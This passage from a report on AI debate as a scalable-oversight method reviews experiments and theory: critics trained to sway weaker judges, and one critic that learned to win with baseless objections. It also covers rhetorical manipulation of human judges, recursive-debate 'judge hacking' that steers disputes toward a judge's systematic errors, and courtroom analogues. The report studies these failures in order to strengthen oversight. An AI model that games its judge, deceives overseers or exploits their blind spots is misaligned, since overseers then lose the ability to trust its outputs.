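Some of the delay may have come from slower training, though. To keep debate training stable, Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. A run without a critic at the same pace would show how much this contributed. They calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher, but acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

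When Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers, it soon learned from the training rewards to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, with or without a critic. They call this a relatively mild test because a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct.

In a separate experiment, they used the true answers to train the critic. It quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But it improved only slowly when its reward depended on getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, so a critic that can recognize the right answer may still have trouble persuading the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change.

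### Does the critic have to train too?

Kenton and colleagues also tried a critic that didn't learn. In these preliminary runs, the proposer did no better than without a critic, and sometimes did worse. They concluded that the proposer and critic have to train together.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result in 2026 using a substitute for training that needs less compute. For each of 28 programming, logic and formal mathematics questions, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer chose the solutions, and the critic the critiques, that most persuaded the judge. On programming questions without a critic, choosing more persuasive solutions lowered accuracy. Adding critiques prevented this drop, but choosing more persuasive ones made almost no further difference.

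The two results may be compatible. Training can teach a proposer a trick that works on every question, which choosing the best of several drafts can't do. A proposer that trains for long enough might learn to get past a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment also tested too few questions to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

### Why critics exploited the judge in one experiment

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment that also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

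Kenton and colleagues think the problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, and the researchers had limited its hidden reasoning to make room for improvement. A critic with few real mistakes to find has more incentive to invent them. But easy problems can't fully explain the exploitation, because the critic also dominated on Kenton and colleagues' harder problems until they added word limits. A weak judge also makes exploitation easier. Their weakened judge was easily swayed even with word limits, and in the concurrent experiment, a stronger judge delayed the exploitation but didn't prevent it.

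The word limits are the most likely cause of the difference, because they are the only feature of the other experiment that Kenton and colleagues tested by adding it to their own setup. This isn't certain, since the two experiments also used different models and training methods. The critic's incentives don't explain the difference, because both experiments rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected the solution.

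The proposer kept improving while the verdicts got worse, which can happen as long as the judge accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose half of the solutions are right, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so it is correct 80% of the time. After the critic learns to exploit it, the judge accepts only 40% of the right solutions and 5% of the wrong ones, and its accuracy falls to 67.5%. Right solutions still earn more reward on average, so the proposer can still learn from the verdicts. Learning stops only if the judge accepts right and wrong solutions at the same rate, for example by rejecting everything.

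### Measuring the reward for honesty

Judge accuracy doesn't directly measure that incentive. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure that does, called the agent score difference. They run a protocol twice on each question, once with the AI agent arguing for the right answer and once with it arguing for the wrong one. The agent's score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the agent's answer, so

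agent score difference = log(probability when the agent is right) − log(probability when the agent is wrong).

If the judge assigns the agent's answer a probability of 80% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A positive difference means the agent does better by being honest. A judge who always believes the agent assigns 100% in both cases, so the difference is zero, however often the agent is right.

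The measure therefore doesn't depend on how often today's models lie, which may not predict how often future models will. It also makes different protocols easier to compare, because nobody has to decide how often a consultant should argue for the wrong answer. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, both runs produce the same debate, so the measure amounts to scoring the judge.

However, the result can depend on the scoring rule. If we treat the acceptance rates in the example of the exploited judge as probabilities, the difference between their logarithms rises from log(90/30), or 1.10, to log(40/5), or 2.08. Subtracting the rates themselves gives the opposite result, a fall from 60 percentage points to 35. Developers would need to choose the scoring rule that matches the reward they use in training.

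Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school mathematics problems. The agents were stronger than the judge, GPT-4o-mini, and some could use a calculator. To avoid infinite scores, the researchers replaced the logarithm with squared errors, which gives results between −2 and 2:

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 |
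| Judge reads one argument from one side | 1.23 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate again beats consultancy easily but has a much smaller lead over the judge alone. For a judge alone or a simultaneous debate, the difference on this scale is 4*p* − 2, where *p* is the average probability the judge gives to the right answer. By this formula, debate raised that probability from about 81% to 85%. The judge seems to have been easier to manipulate when it could question the consultant, since reading a single argument did much less harm.

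The measure relies on models to argue dishonestly when told to, and they may do this less skilfully than a model that had learned to deceive. Because it is an average, it can also hide a few questions on which lying works very well. Calculating it also requires knowing the right answers.

### Tasks that have no answer key

Almost all of these experiments used questions with known answers, but developers would need debate most for work without them, such as research plans. The critic in the tree example succeeded by giving the judge a small case it could work out, but a critic of a research plan might point to a doubtful assumption that would take months to test. Kenton and colleagues expect judges on such tasks to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

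Mathematics is harder to judge than other tasks in one respect, though. Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide only whether the final answer was correct. An answer can still be right when the critic exposes a bad step, so the judge may have to solve the problem again, whereas a judge assessing the reasoning could stop at the mistake.

For tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with a weaker judge and checking the results with a stronger judge that is kept out of training. This would reveal exploitation that fools only the weaker judge, but not mistakes that both judges make.

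## How persuasion can win without truth

A debate fails when something unrelated to the truth sways the judge and the opponent can't cancel the effect. For example, a judge's preference for long speeches does no harm if both sides write equally long ones, and the same is true of jargon that impresses the judge if the opponent can translate it and the judge then discounts it. Researchers have shown many times that judges can be swayed, but they know much less about how often an opponent can cancel the effect.

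### Debates rewritten to mislead

In their detective-story experiment, Liu and colleagues tested four rhetorical techniques: logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon, extra length and anchoring, which means getting the judge to settle on an early piece of information and weigh everything else against it. For the alternative to the real culprit in each story, they chose the innocent character whom readers of a mystery website most often thought guilty.

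AI models first wrote a plain debate for each story, using only facts from the story. The researchers then had one side's argument and rebuttal rewritten with one of the techniques and left the other side's speeches unchanged. They did this twice for each technique and each side, which added 64 manipulated debates to the four plain ones. The 369 participants earned an extra 50 cents for picking the real culprit.

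| Technique | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Extra length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the combined result is statistically significant, so the experiment shows that this kind of rhetoric can change verdicts, but it does not show which technique is responsible.

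A shift like this does more harm when the case is close. The 8.6-point shift here multiplies the odds of a vote for the manipulating side by about 1.43. Judges in this experiment were right only about half the time, and starting from 50%, accuracy falls to 41% when the wrong side uses a trick of that strength. If judges would otherwise be right 88% of the time, the same change in the odds lowers accuracy only to 84%.

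Liu and colleagues had six AI models judge every manipulated debate beforehand. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. Because of this selection, the 8.6 points are closer to what might happen if a debater found arguments that worked on AI judges and then used them on people than to the effect of ordinary rhetoric.

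After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the technique. Those who identified the side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the manipulation may have cancelled its effect, but people who had already rejected a side may also have been quicker to call it biased.

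Participants who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Here too, the cause is unclear, because citing evidence may be a result of finding the answer. In one story, a mother says her missing son left his packed lunch on the kitchen counter, but the lunch is in his school locker. A participant who spots this has solved the case and will naturally mention the lunch.

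### Looking for confirmation

Judges can also mislead themselves. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also got research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

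Participants were right 74% of the time without these questions and 73% with them. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done at least as well by accepting everything it said. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Many considered an answer supported if they found nothing that contradicted it. One participant wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

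An opponent could supply the missing contradiction. In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question GPT-3.5, after showing half of them AI-written arguments for both answers. Those who saw the arguments deferred to the model less and were more accurate on questions it had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those who saw no arguments, but the difference wasn't significant, and the model alone scored 75%. They were also slightly worse calibrated.

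Hearing both sides can protect a false belief as well as a true one. This happened with the Claude Sonnet 4 judges to which Carro and colleagues had assigned true or false beliefs:

| Judge's assigned belief | Accuracy in consultancy, before → after | Accuracy in debate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| True | 92% → 75% | 91% → 93% |
| False | 11% → 21% | 13% → 8% |

A single adviser pulled some judges away from their initial beliefs, whether true or false. A debate gave every judge an argument for what it already believed, and on average the judges moved further toward that belief. Other models behaved differently. When Gemini 2.5 Pro started with the false belief, for example, its accuracy rose from 4% to 20% after a debate. All these judges were acting under instructions, so the results are weak evidence about people with sincere convictions.

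### Persuasion with nobody to answer back

In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, the AI faced no opposing debater. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 AI models could change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

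The researchers also trained a model to predict which reply would change someone's mind, and used it to choose among at least 12 drafts at each turn. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine. They checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

This doesn't show that false claims persuade people better than true ones, because a model that has to produce more and more claims may run out of sound ones. But a debater rewarded for persuasion could face the same pressure to keep adding claims, and a judge impressed by the amount of evidence may not have time to check it.

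The amount of text AI systems write also seems to explain why they now persuade better than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and averaged 294 words per reply to their 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

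Facts can also lead people towards the truth. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories through conversation. The AI was much less effective when it had to avoid evidence and reasoned counterarguments. Telling people beforehand that it would try to persuade them made no detectable difference.

These results measure how far one speaker can move a listener. A debate's verdict depends on the difference between two speakers' effects on the judge, so the results don't settle what happens in a debate. If each side could move a judge by ten points unopposed, the effects might cancel. The political experiments measured agreement with opinions, so they also can't show whether listeners ended up closer to a correct answer.

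### Can the opponent expose the trick?

Defenders of debate can reply that both sides can use the same tricks and that either side can expose the other's. The first point holds for techniques such as jargon. Suppose the right side would normally win 70% of the time and a technique multiplies its user's odds of winning by 1.43. If only the wrong side uses it, the right side's chance falls to 62%, but if both use it equally well, it returns to 70%. The earlier finding that more persuasive AI debaters made AI judges more accurate also supports this reply.

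Some advantages are available to only one side, though. If the false answer matches a common misconception, only the dishonest debater can exploit it. Even when both sides can use a trick and its effects cancel out, training may still teach them to use it, because whichever side gives it up starts to lose.

Exposing a trick takes two steps. The opponent has to find it, and the judge has to accept the explanation. Let *f* be the probability that the opponent finds the trick and *j* the probability that the judge then accepts the explanation. If an unexposed trick gains a debater *g* and an exposed one costs *c*, using it pays on average when

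*f* × *j* < *g* / (*g* + *c*).

Suppose a debater gains as much from a successful trick as they lose from an exposed one. Trickery then benefits the debater on average if the judge sees through it less than half the time. If an opponent finds 90% of tricks but the judge accepts only half of the opponent's explanations, the judge sees through just 45% of tricks (0.9 × 0.5), so trickery still benefits the debater. If the judge accepts 60% of the explanations, the figure rises to 54% and the benefit disappears. Punishing exposed tricks more heavily would also help, but it would give debaters more reason to make false accusations.

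Some evidence suggests that judges are a greater weakness in debate than debaters. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates from their 2024 experiments in which their strongest AI judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, and the honest debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw. The other 12 debates used questions from TruthfulQA. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater won by reading it in a way that suited its answer. In two more, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. Because the researchers picked only failures, the sample doesn't show how often a correct explanation succeeds.

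Liu and colleagues' experiment can't settle this question either, even though it used debates. They manipulated one side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent rebutted the original, plain version and never pointed out the jargon or the fallacy. They also never manipulated both sides of the same debate. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of unanswered manipulation. A fairer test would let the opponent read the manipulated speech before replying, and would include debates in which both sides manipulate.

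The best evidence that an opponent helps comes from a 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues. Adding a critic kept the verdicts informative for much longer, although the critic sometimes relied on tricks too.

Some forms of influence may be impossible to counter with argument. Kovařík and Carey point out that a debater could try to bribe or threaten the judge, and that this could work even if the debater can't follow through, as long as the judge believes the promise or threat. The opponent can correctly object that a threat is improper, but that doesn't make the judge less afraid of it.

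### Leading the debate to the judge's mistakes

In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider debates that break a question into smaller and smaller claims. As Carro and colleagues summarise their argument, systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and safety should be measured by how the judge does on the worst claims a debater can reach rather than by the judge's average accuracy.

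Suppose an honest argument rests on 1,024 small claims, all true, and the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims. The judge will then side with a dishonest critic on about ten of them. The critic chooses which claim to dispute, so it needs to find only one of those ten. A judge who is 99% accurate on individual claims could therefore be wrong in nearly every debate against a critic who knows which claims the judge will reject.

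*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a rule to stop a dishonest proposer from relying on the judge's mistakes. Before the debate, the critic commits to a way of picking out questions that people are likely to get wrong. It may replace the human answers to those questions with its own, as long as they make up no more than a small share, ε, of all questions. With ideal debaters, the proposer then wins only if it has an argument that holds even if the human answers to any such share of questions are wrong. Buhl and colleagues similarly suggest, for their safety case, letting debaters block questions they expect the human judge to get wrong.

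The full list of questions on which the critic would reject the human answer is too long to write down, so the post uses a saved copy of the critic from the start of the debate, as in cross-examination. The copy is asked, one question at a time, whether it would reject the human answer. A random sample of questions shows whether it rejects too many.

It is hard to decide which questions to sample. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate into that 1%. One commenter objected that a dishonest critic could use its whole allowance on the few questions that decide the dispute, and asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The reply was that larger teams of experts with more time could check some human answers, or developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and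 then lower it slightly. The second method would set ε to the error rate the system can tolerate, which may be lower than the judges' real error rate.

### Helping judges resist

Most remedies aimed at judges have not been tested directly in debate. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that make judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies before deciding. They cite research on courts in which such aids reduced variation between judges' decisions, but judges can agree more without becoming more accurate.

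Recchia and colleagues gave some participants a list of research questions, which served as a kind of checklist. Among the first 67 participants, those who had the questions did significantly worse than those who didn't. Experts later looked at the cases where GPT-4 was wrong and judged that only 39% of its questions would have led a non-expert towards the right answer. A checklist written by people who know a field's common errors might do better.

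Telling judges to concentrate on physical evidence might improve their accuracy, since judges who cited it were right 77% of the time. To test this, researchers would have to give that instruction to a randomly chosen half of the judges. Debaters would also adapt, for instance by describing irrelevant objects in detail, just as they can quote a verified passage that proves nothing.

Training judges to recognise particular techniques might help more than a general warning, which had no detectable effect in *Just the Facts*. Some participants spotted the manipulated side in the detective stories, which also suggests that training might help. But training could also make judges suspicious of an honest expert who needs a technical term, so an experiment would have to measure how often trained judges reject the right side.

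Length limits have better support, although the relevant persuasion experiments had no opponent arguing the other side. Holding AI to human length and speed removed its advantage over coached debaters. A milder limit may do little. In *Just the Facts*, telling the AI to be brief halved its output without measurably reducing its persuasive effect.

Mixed panels have been tested most directly, with the modest results described earlier. A panel protects against a trick only if the trick fails on most members.

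## What courts and other adversarial procedures show about deciding facts

Courts have dealt for centuries with advocates who mislead and judges who believe them. They have tried both having the two sides argue against each other and having the judge investigate. They also govern the argument with rules that most AI debate protocols lack.

### Who gathers the evidence and who asks the questions

In adversarial procedure, which England and the United States use, each side collects its own evidence, calls its own witnesses and questions the other side's. The judge or jury mostly listens. In inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe, public officials gather the evidence into a file. The judge reads the file before the trial and does most of the questioning. A witness first tells the story freely, then answers the judge, and finally takes questions from the lawyers (Damaska 1975,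 *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*).

The real systems differ less than this suggests. Diamond and Zeisel (1977), reviewing the book *Procedural Justice*, point out that continental lawyers also oppose each other and propose most of the evidence, and that some American judges ask many questions.

A judge who has read the case file starts with a theory and may be more receptive to testimony that fits it, much like the people who looked for confirmation of GPT-4's answers. A judge who only listens can keep an open mind for longer, but never hears about facts that neither side wants to mention. Damaska also warns that lawyers can change witnesses' memories while preparing them, because witnesses fill gaps with what the lawyer seems to expect.

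Experts tend to favour the side that hires them, even when they are supposed to be neutral. UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* describes an experiment in which 118 experts attended a training course in return for later paid work assessing sex offenders. When the experts returned, the researchers gave them all the same four files but led half to believe they were working for the prosecution and half for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give the offenders higher risk scores.

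### Why rival advocates might bring out the truth

Economists have worked out when competition between biased advocates reveals the facts. The best-known analysis is Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986).

A seller delivers 100 crates of fruit, and 30 are spoiled. The buyer wants the judge to believe the number is high, and the seller wants it to seem low. Both know the true number. Either can open crates in front of the judge as proof, but neither can fake a crate's condition. The judge is naive and picks the middle of whatever range the evidence leaves open.

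If only the buyer speaks, the buyer opens the 30 spoiled crates and stops. The number could be anything from 30 to 100, so the judge says 65. If the seller can reply, the seller opens the 70 sound crates. Only one number is now possible, and even a naive judge gets it right. The result changes if any of the conditions fails:

| Situation | Range left open | Judge's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer alone | 30 to 100 | 65 |
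| Buyer and seller | 30 | 30 |
| Neither can prove anything | 0 to 100 | 50 |
| Both gain from a high figure, because an insurer pays | 30 to 100 | 65 |
| Seller can get at only 40 of the sound crates | 30 to 60 | 45 |
| Each side has time to open only 20 crates | 20 to 80 | 50 |

A more sophisticated judge would not need the seller, because he would know that the buyer would have opened every spoiled crate and could conclude that the unopened ones were sound. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition may be unnecessary when the judge reasons this way and knows enough about the facts at issue and what the parties want. When the judge is naive or poorly informed, competition doesn't generally solve the problem, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, the condition for full disclosure is that, for every possible truth, someone wants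 it known.

Proving facts takes work, and each side may do less of it if the other is likely to do it instead. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when proving things takes effort, adding another source of information can leave the decision-maker worse off.

Debates about hidden stories nearly meet these conditions, except that the debaters have limited space, as in the last row of the table. In a debate about a research plan, much of what matters may be impossible for either side to prove.

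### What silence can reveal

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, argues that hearing the two parties is better than having the arbitrator investigate alone, even if the arbitrator could be as well informed as the parties are on average. This is because the arbitrator can learn something when neither party proves its case.

Suppose a customer and a manufacturer disagree about whether a machine left the factory with a fault. Both answers are equally likely, and a single test report would settle the matter. The manufacturer has an 80% chance of having the report, and the customer independently has a 20% chance. Neither will disclose it if it helps the other side. An arbitrator who investigates alone finds the report 50% of the time, the average of the two.

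The investigating arbitrator is right whenever the report is found and half the time when it isn't, so 75% of the time overall. When the two parties produce the evidence, the arbitrator can also draw a conclusion from their silence. If the manufacturer is in the right, it will produce the report unless it doesn't have it, so there is silence 20% of the time. If the customer is in the right, there is silence 80% of the time. Silence therefore favours the customer by four to one, and the arbitrator should put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. The arbitrator is then wrong only when the manufacturer is in the right but has no report, which happens in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of cases, so accuracy rises from 75% to 90%.

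The arbitrator has to know which side probably has the evidence. If each party in this example had a 50% chance of holding the report, the arbitrator would learn nothing from silence, and the two procedures would be equally accurate. Two copies of one AI model with the same documents have equal access to evidence, so a judge can't draw this inference from their silence.

Advocates can also distort a case by showing only the extremes. Suppose five surveyors value a house at £190,000, £200,000, £205,000, £210,000 and £295,000. The buyer presents the lowest figure and the seller the highest. A judge who splits the difference arrives at £242,500, while the average of all five is £220,000. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) presents a model in which the adversarial judge likewise relies on each side's most favourable evidence, while the inquisitorial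 judge averages a sample. The adversarial system has the advantage of the parties' better information, the inquisitorial system has the advantage of a neutral investigator, and neither always does better.

### Experiments with students as lawyers

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began testing these procedures in the laboratory. *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (1972) reports an experiment they ran with Allan Lind, in which students acted as judges in the case of a man who had used force when he was attacked in a tavern. The students heard 50 short statements of fact, 25 suggesting that the man had acted lawfully and 25 that he hadn't. Two people presented one set each in the adversarial version, while one person presented both sets in the inquisitorial version.

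The researchers made half of the judges expect guilt by first telling them about a series of similar cases, most of them unlawful. These judges found the man guilty more often when one person presented all the facts than when two opponents did. Among judges without this expectation, the procedure made no significant difference. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what an obvious partisan tells them but are less wary of someone who seems neutral.

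Damaska objects that this experiment did not test fact-finding. The judges never had to decide whether a statement was true, so their task was closer to weighing closing speeches. The case also had no known correct answer, so the judges who resisted their bias may have been the ones who got it wrong.

The next experiment, reported in Lind, Thibaut and Walker's *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), looked at the lawyers. In it, 104 law students investigated a similar case by buying facts with points they thought were worth money. Some were partisans, whose pay partly depended on winning. Others were neutral and were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers controlled how many of the facts favoured each side.

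Partisans did not generally search harder. They bought more facts only when the evidence was going against them, about 26 on average compared with 20 for neutral students in the same position. They then passed on almost nothing that hurt their client. The researchers combined the students' choices into pairs to see what a judge would have received:

| Share of discovered facts that favoured a party | Share presented by two partisans | Share presented by two neutral lawyers | Share presented by a partisan for that party and a neutral opponent |
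|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 64% | 75% | 88% |

Two partisans made an uneven case look closer than it was. Lind and colleagues see an advantage in this when the first facts found are unrepresentative, because the losing side looks for more. But if the first facts were a fair sample, the judge gets a misleading picture. The number of different facts presented was about the same in every system (18 to 20), and each figure comes from only five to ten pairs.

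This effect can be stronger in AI debates with equal turns. Both sides fill their turns, so the judge sees about as much argument for each answer even when nearly all the evidence favours one. The last column of the table is also relevant to debates between a proposer who defends an answer and a critic who is free to agree. They resemble a partisan facing a neutral opponent, a combination that always helped the partisan in this experiment.

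Diamond and Zeisel doubt that real lawyers would behave like the students. A lawyer with many cases might neglect a weak one to work on another that can still be won. This objection matters less for AI debaters, since a developer can give each side of every debate the same computing power.

### Finding a fact that one side wants to hide

Later experiments used a case with a right answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), Block, Parker and colleagues had two participants compete before a referee. One deserved to lose and knew a hidden fact that would show it. In the adversarial version, the two participants controlled the questioning and the referee only listened. In the inquisitorial version, the referee asked the questions.

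Which procedure worked better depended on what the deserving side knew. When only the undeserving side knew anything about the damaging fact, the referee's questions uncovered it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When the deserving side had a clue about the fact, the adversarial procedure did better. An opponent has an advantage over the referee only when they have a clue that shows them what to ask.

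This fits what Elasky and colleagues found about when an AI critic helps. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument likewise has no clue to where the flaw is.

*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000) follows up on the cases in which the hidden fact stayed hidden. Shin's theory implies that adversarial referees should do better in these cases because they can learn from silence. In the experiment, inquisitorial referees were more accurate, and adversarial referees were more inclined to split the disputed money evenly. The inference from silence may be sound in theory but hard for people to make.

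### Competing experts who may lie

The crate example assumes that nobody can fake the evidence. In Boudreau and McCubbins's 2008 experiments, competing experts were free to lie. Competition still led them to tell the truth often enough to improve jurors' decisions, although game theory had predicted otherwise.

In *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), students playing jurors answered mathematics problems with the help of two experts who had opposing interests. Competition alone did not benefit all students equally, and the less skilled still did worse than the more skilled. The gap closed when the researchers added a penalty for lying or a chance that someone would check the experts' statements.

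This supports debate as a source of advice but not as a complete procedure, because the weaker jurors needed a check on the experts from outside the argument. The experimenters knew which expert to fine because they could verify the answer to a mathematics problem, which they could not have done for a question that nobody can check.

### How often courts get the facts right

A baseball league can check its umpires against a radar system. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, reports that human umpires get about 8% of ball and strike calls wrong. Courts have no comparable way to check their verdicts, so researchers compare juries with judges, or count convictions that later turned out to be mistaken.

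For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that juries had tried:

| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted | Jury could not agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge would have acquitted | 13.4% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Judge would have convicted | 16.9% | 62.0% | 4.4% |

Excluding hung juries, judge and jury reached the same verdict in about 80% of trials. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because both usually convicted. If each had convicted the same share of defendants but chosen them at random, they would still have agreed about 62% of the time. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005) found essentially the same rate of agreement in more than 300 trials nearly half a century later.

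Agreement gives a rough idea of accuracy if we are willing to make assumptions. Suppose judge and jury are each right with probability *a* and make mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)².

If judge and jury were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, agreement of 80% would mean that each was right about 89% of the time. But they hear the same witnesses, so they probably share some mistakes. If both were right in 70% of cases, both wrong in 10%, and only one right in the other 20%, they would still agree 80% of the time, but their average accuracy would be only 80%. In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, Spencer (2007) estimated from the newer data that juries were right in at most 87% of the cases, and cautioned that the sample was not representative.

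Disagreement doesn't always mean that someone got the facts wrong. Kalven and Zeisel traced part of the juries' leniency to jurors' feelings about the law or the defendant. Such a jury may have understood the evidence well.

*Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) reports that of 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 to 2004, 117, or 1.6%, had been exonerated. That figure underestimates wrongful convictions because courts reduce many death sentences to life in prison, and lawyers and courts then examine those cases much less closely. Gross and colleagues estimated that if everyone had remained under threat of execution, at least 4.1% would eventually have been exonerated (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%).

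They consider this estimate conservative because some innocent prisoners would never prove their innocence. It covers only the most serious cases, which differ from ordinary trials in the crimes involved and the effort put into them. It also leaves out guilty people who went free. Still, these wrongful convictions happened despite opposing lawyers and the law's strictest standard of proof.

### The rules around the argument

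Courts don't rely on the opponent alone to keep an advocate honest. AI debate protocols have adopted some of their other safeguards, but only in part:

| Safeguard | In court | In AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | US prosecutors must hand over important evidence that favours the defendant, and parties to a civil case can demand documents from each other | Debaters usually receive the same text, but don't have to reveal what else they know. Questioning a saved copy of the opponent can help |
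| Penalties for lying | A witness who knowingly lies under oath can go to prison | A debater who lies may lose the debate, but most protocols have no separate penalty |
| Exclusion rules | Judges keep out some kinds of unreliable or unfair evidence | Software can flag false quotations, and some protocols limit length. Most other arguments reach the judge |
| Appeal | A higher court can correct legal errors, but usually leaves findings of fact alone | Few protocols have one. Kenton and colleagues suggest checking results with a stronger judge kept out of training |

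Prosecutors can charge a witness with perjury long after the trial, so a lie can be punished even if it fooled everyone in the courtroom. A developer could copy this in debate by checking a random sample of debaters' statements after the verdict and deducting reward for false ones. Suppose a successful lie earns one point and the developer checks 5% of statements thoroughly. The deduction must then exceed 19 points to lower a liar's average reward, because 0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19. The developer would also need a way to find out the truth about the sampled statements, and a wrongly punished honest debater would lose just as much.

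Disclosure is harder to copy in debates between AI models. A court can order a company to hand over its files and punish it for destroying them, but nobody has an equally dependable way to search what an AI model knows. Debaters would also have no reason to expose each other's omissions if they shared a blind spot or both gained from leaving something out.

### A court for scientific facts

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, proposed in 1967 that scientists settle disputed facts in something like a trial. Governments often had to make decisions about technology while experts publicly contradicted one another. Kantrowitz wanted to separate the scientific part of such a decision from the political and moral part, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the judges' findings.

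A presidential advisory task force that Kantrowitz chaired worked out the details in *The Science Court Experiment* (1976). Each side's "case manager" would list the factual claims its case depended on. Claims that the other side accepted would stand. A mediator would try to narrow the differences over the rest, and any claims still in dispute would go to a hearing with cross-examination. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields, so that they could follow the evidence without having taken a side. They would report what was known and how certain it was, but would not recommend policy.

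The plan attracted considerable official interest, but no government made the court a regular institution. The best-known attempt to hold one came in 1977, when Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, suggested a science court on the health and safety effects of a high-voltage power line that farmers were protesting. The two sides never agreed on terms. The protesters also cared about whether the line was needed and who should bear its costs, and a hearing limited to scientific facts would have left those questions out.

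The court's main principle, that it would consider only facts, was thus also a reason to avoid it. Critics such as the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin doubted that anyone could separate the facts from the politics so neatly. Deciding which facts deserve a hearing involves a view about what matters. The court also depended on consent, and a side that benefits from doubt has little reason to agree to a hearing that might remove it.

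### $100,000 on the origin of COVID-19

A private debate came closer to Kantrowitz's idea than any government did. Rootclaim, a company that uses probability calculations to analyse disputed questions, had concluded that the virus behind COVID-19 most likely escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Its founder, Saar Wilf, offered to bet $100,000 on the outcome of a debate. Peter Miller, who had studied the question in his own time, matched the stake and argued that the virus had passed from animals to people at the city's Huanan Seafood Market.

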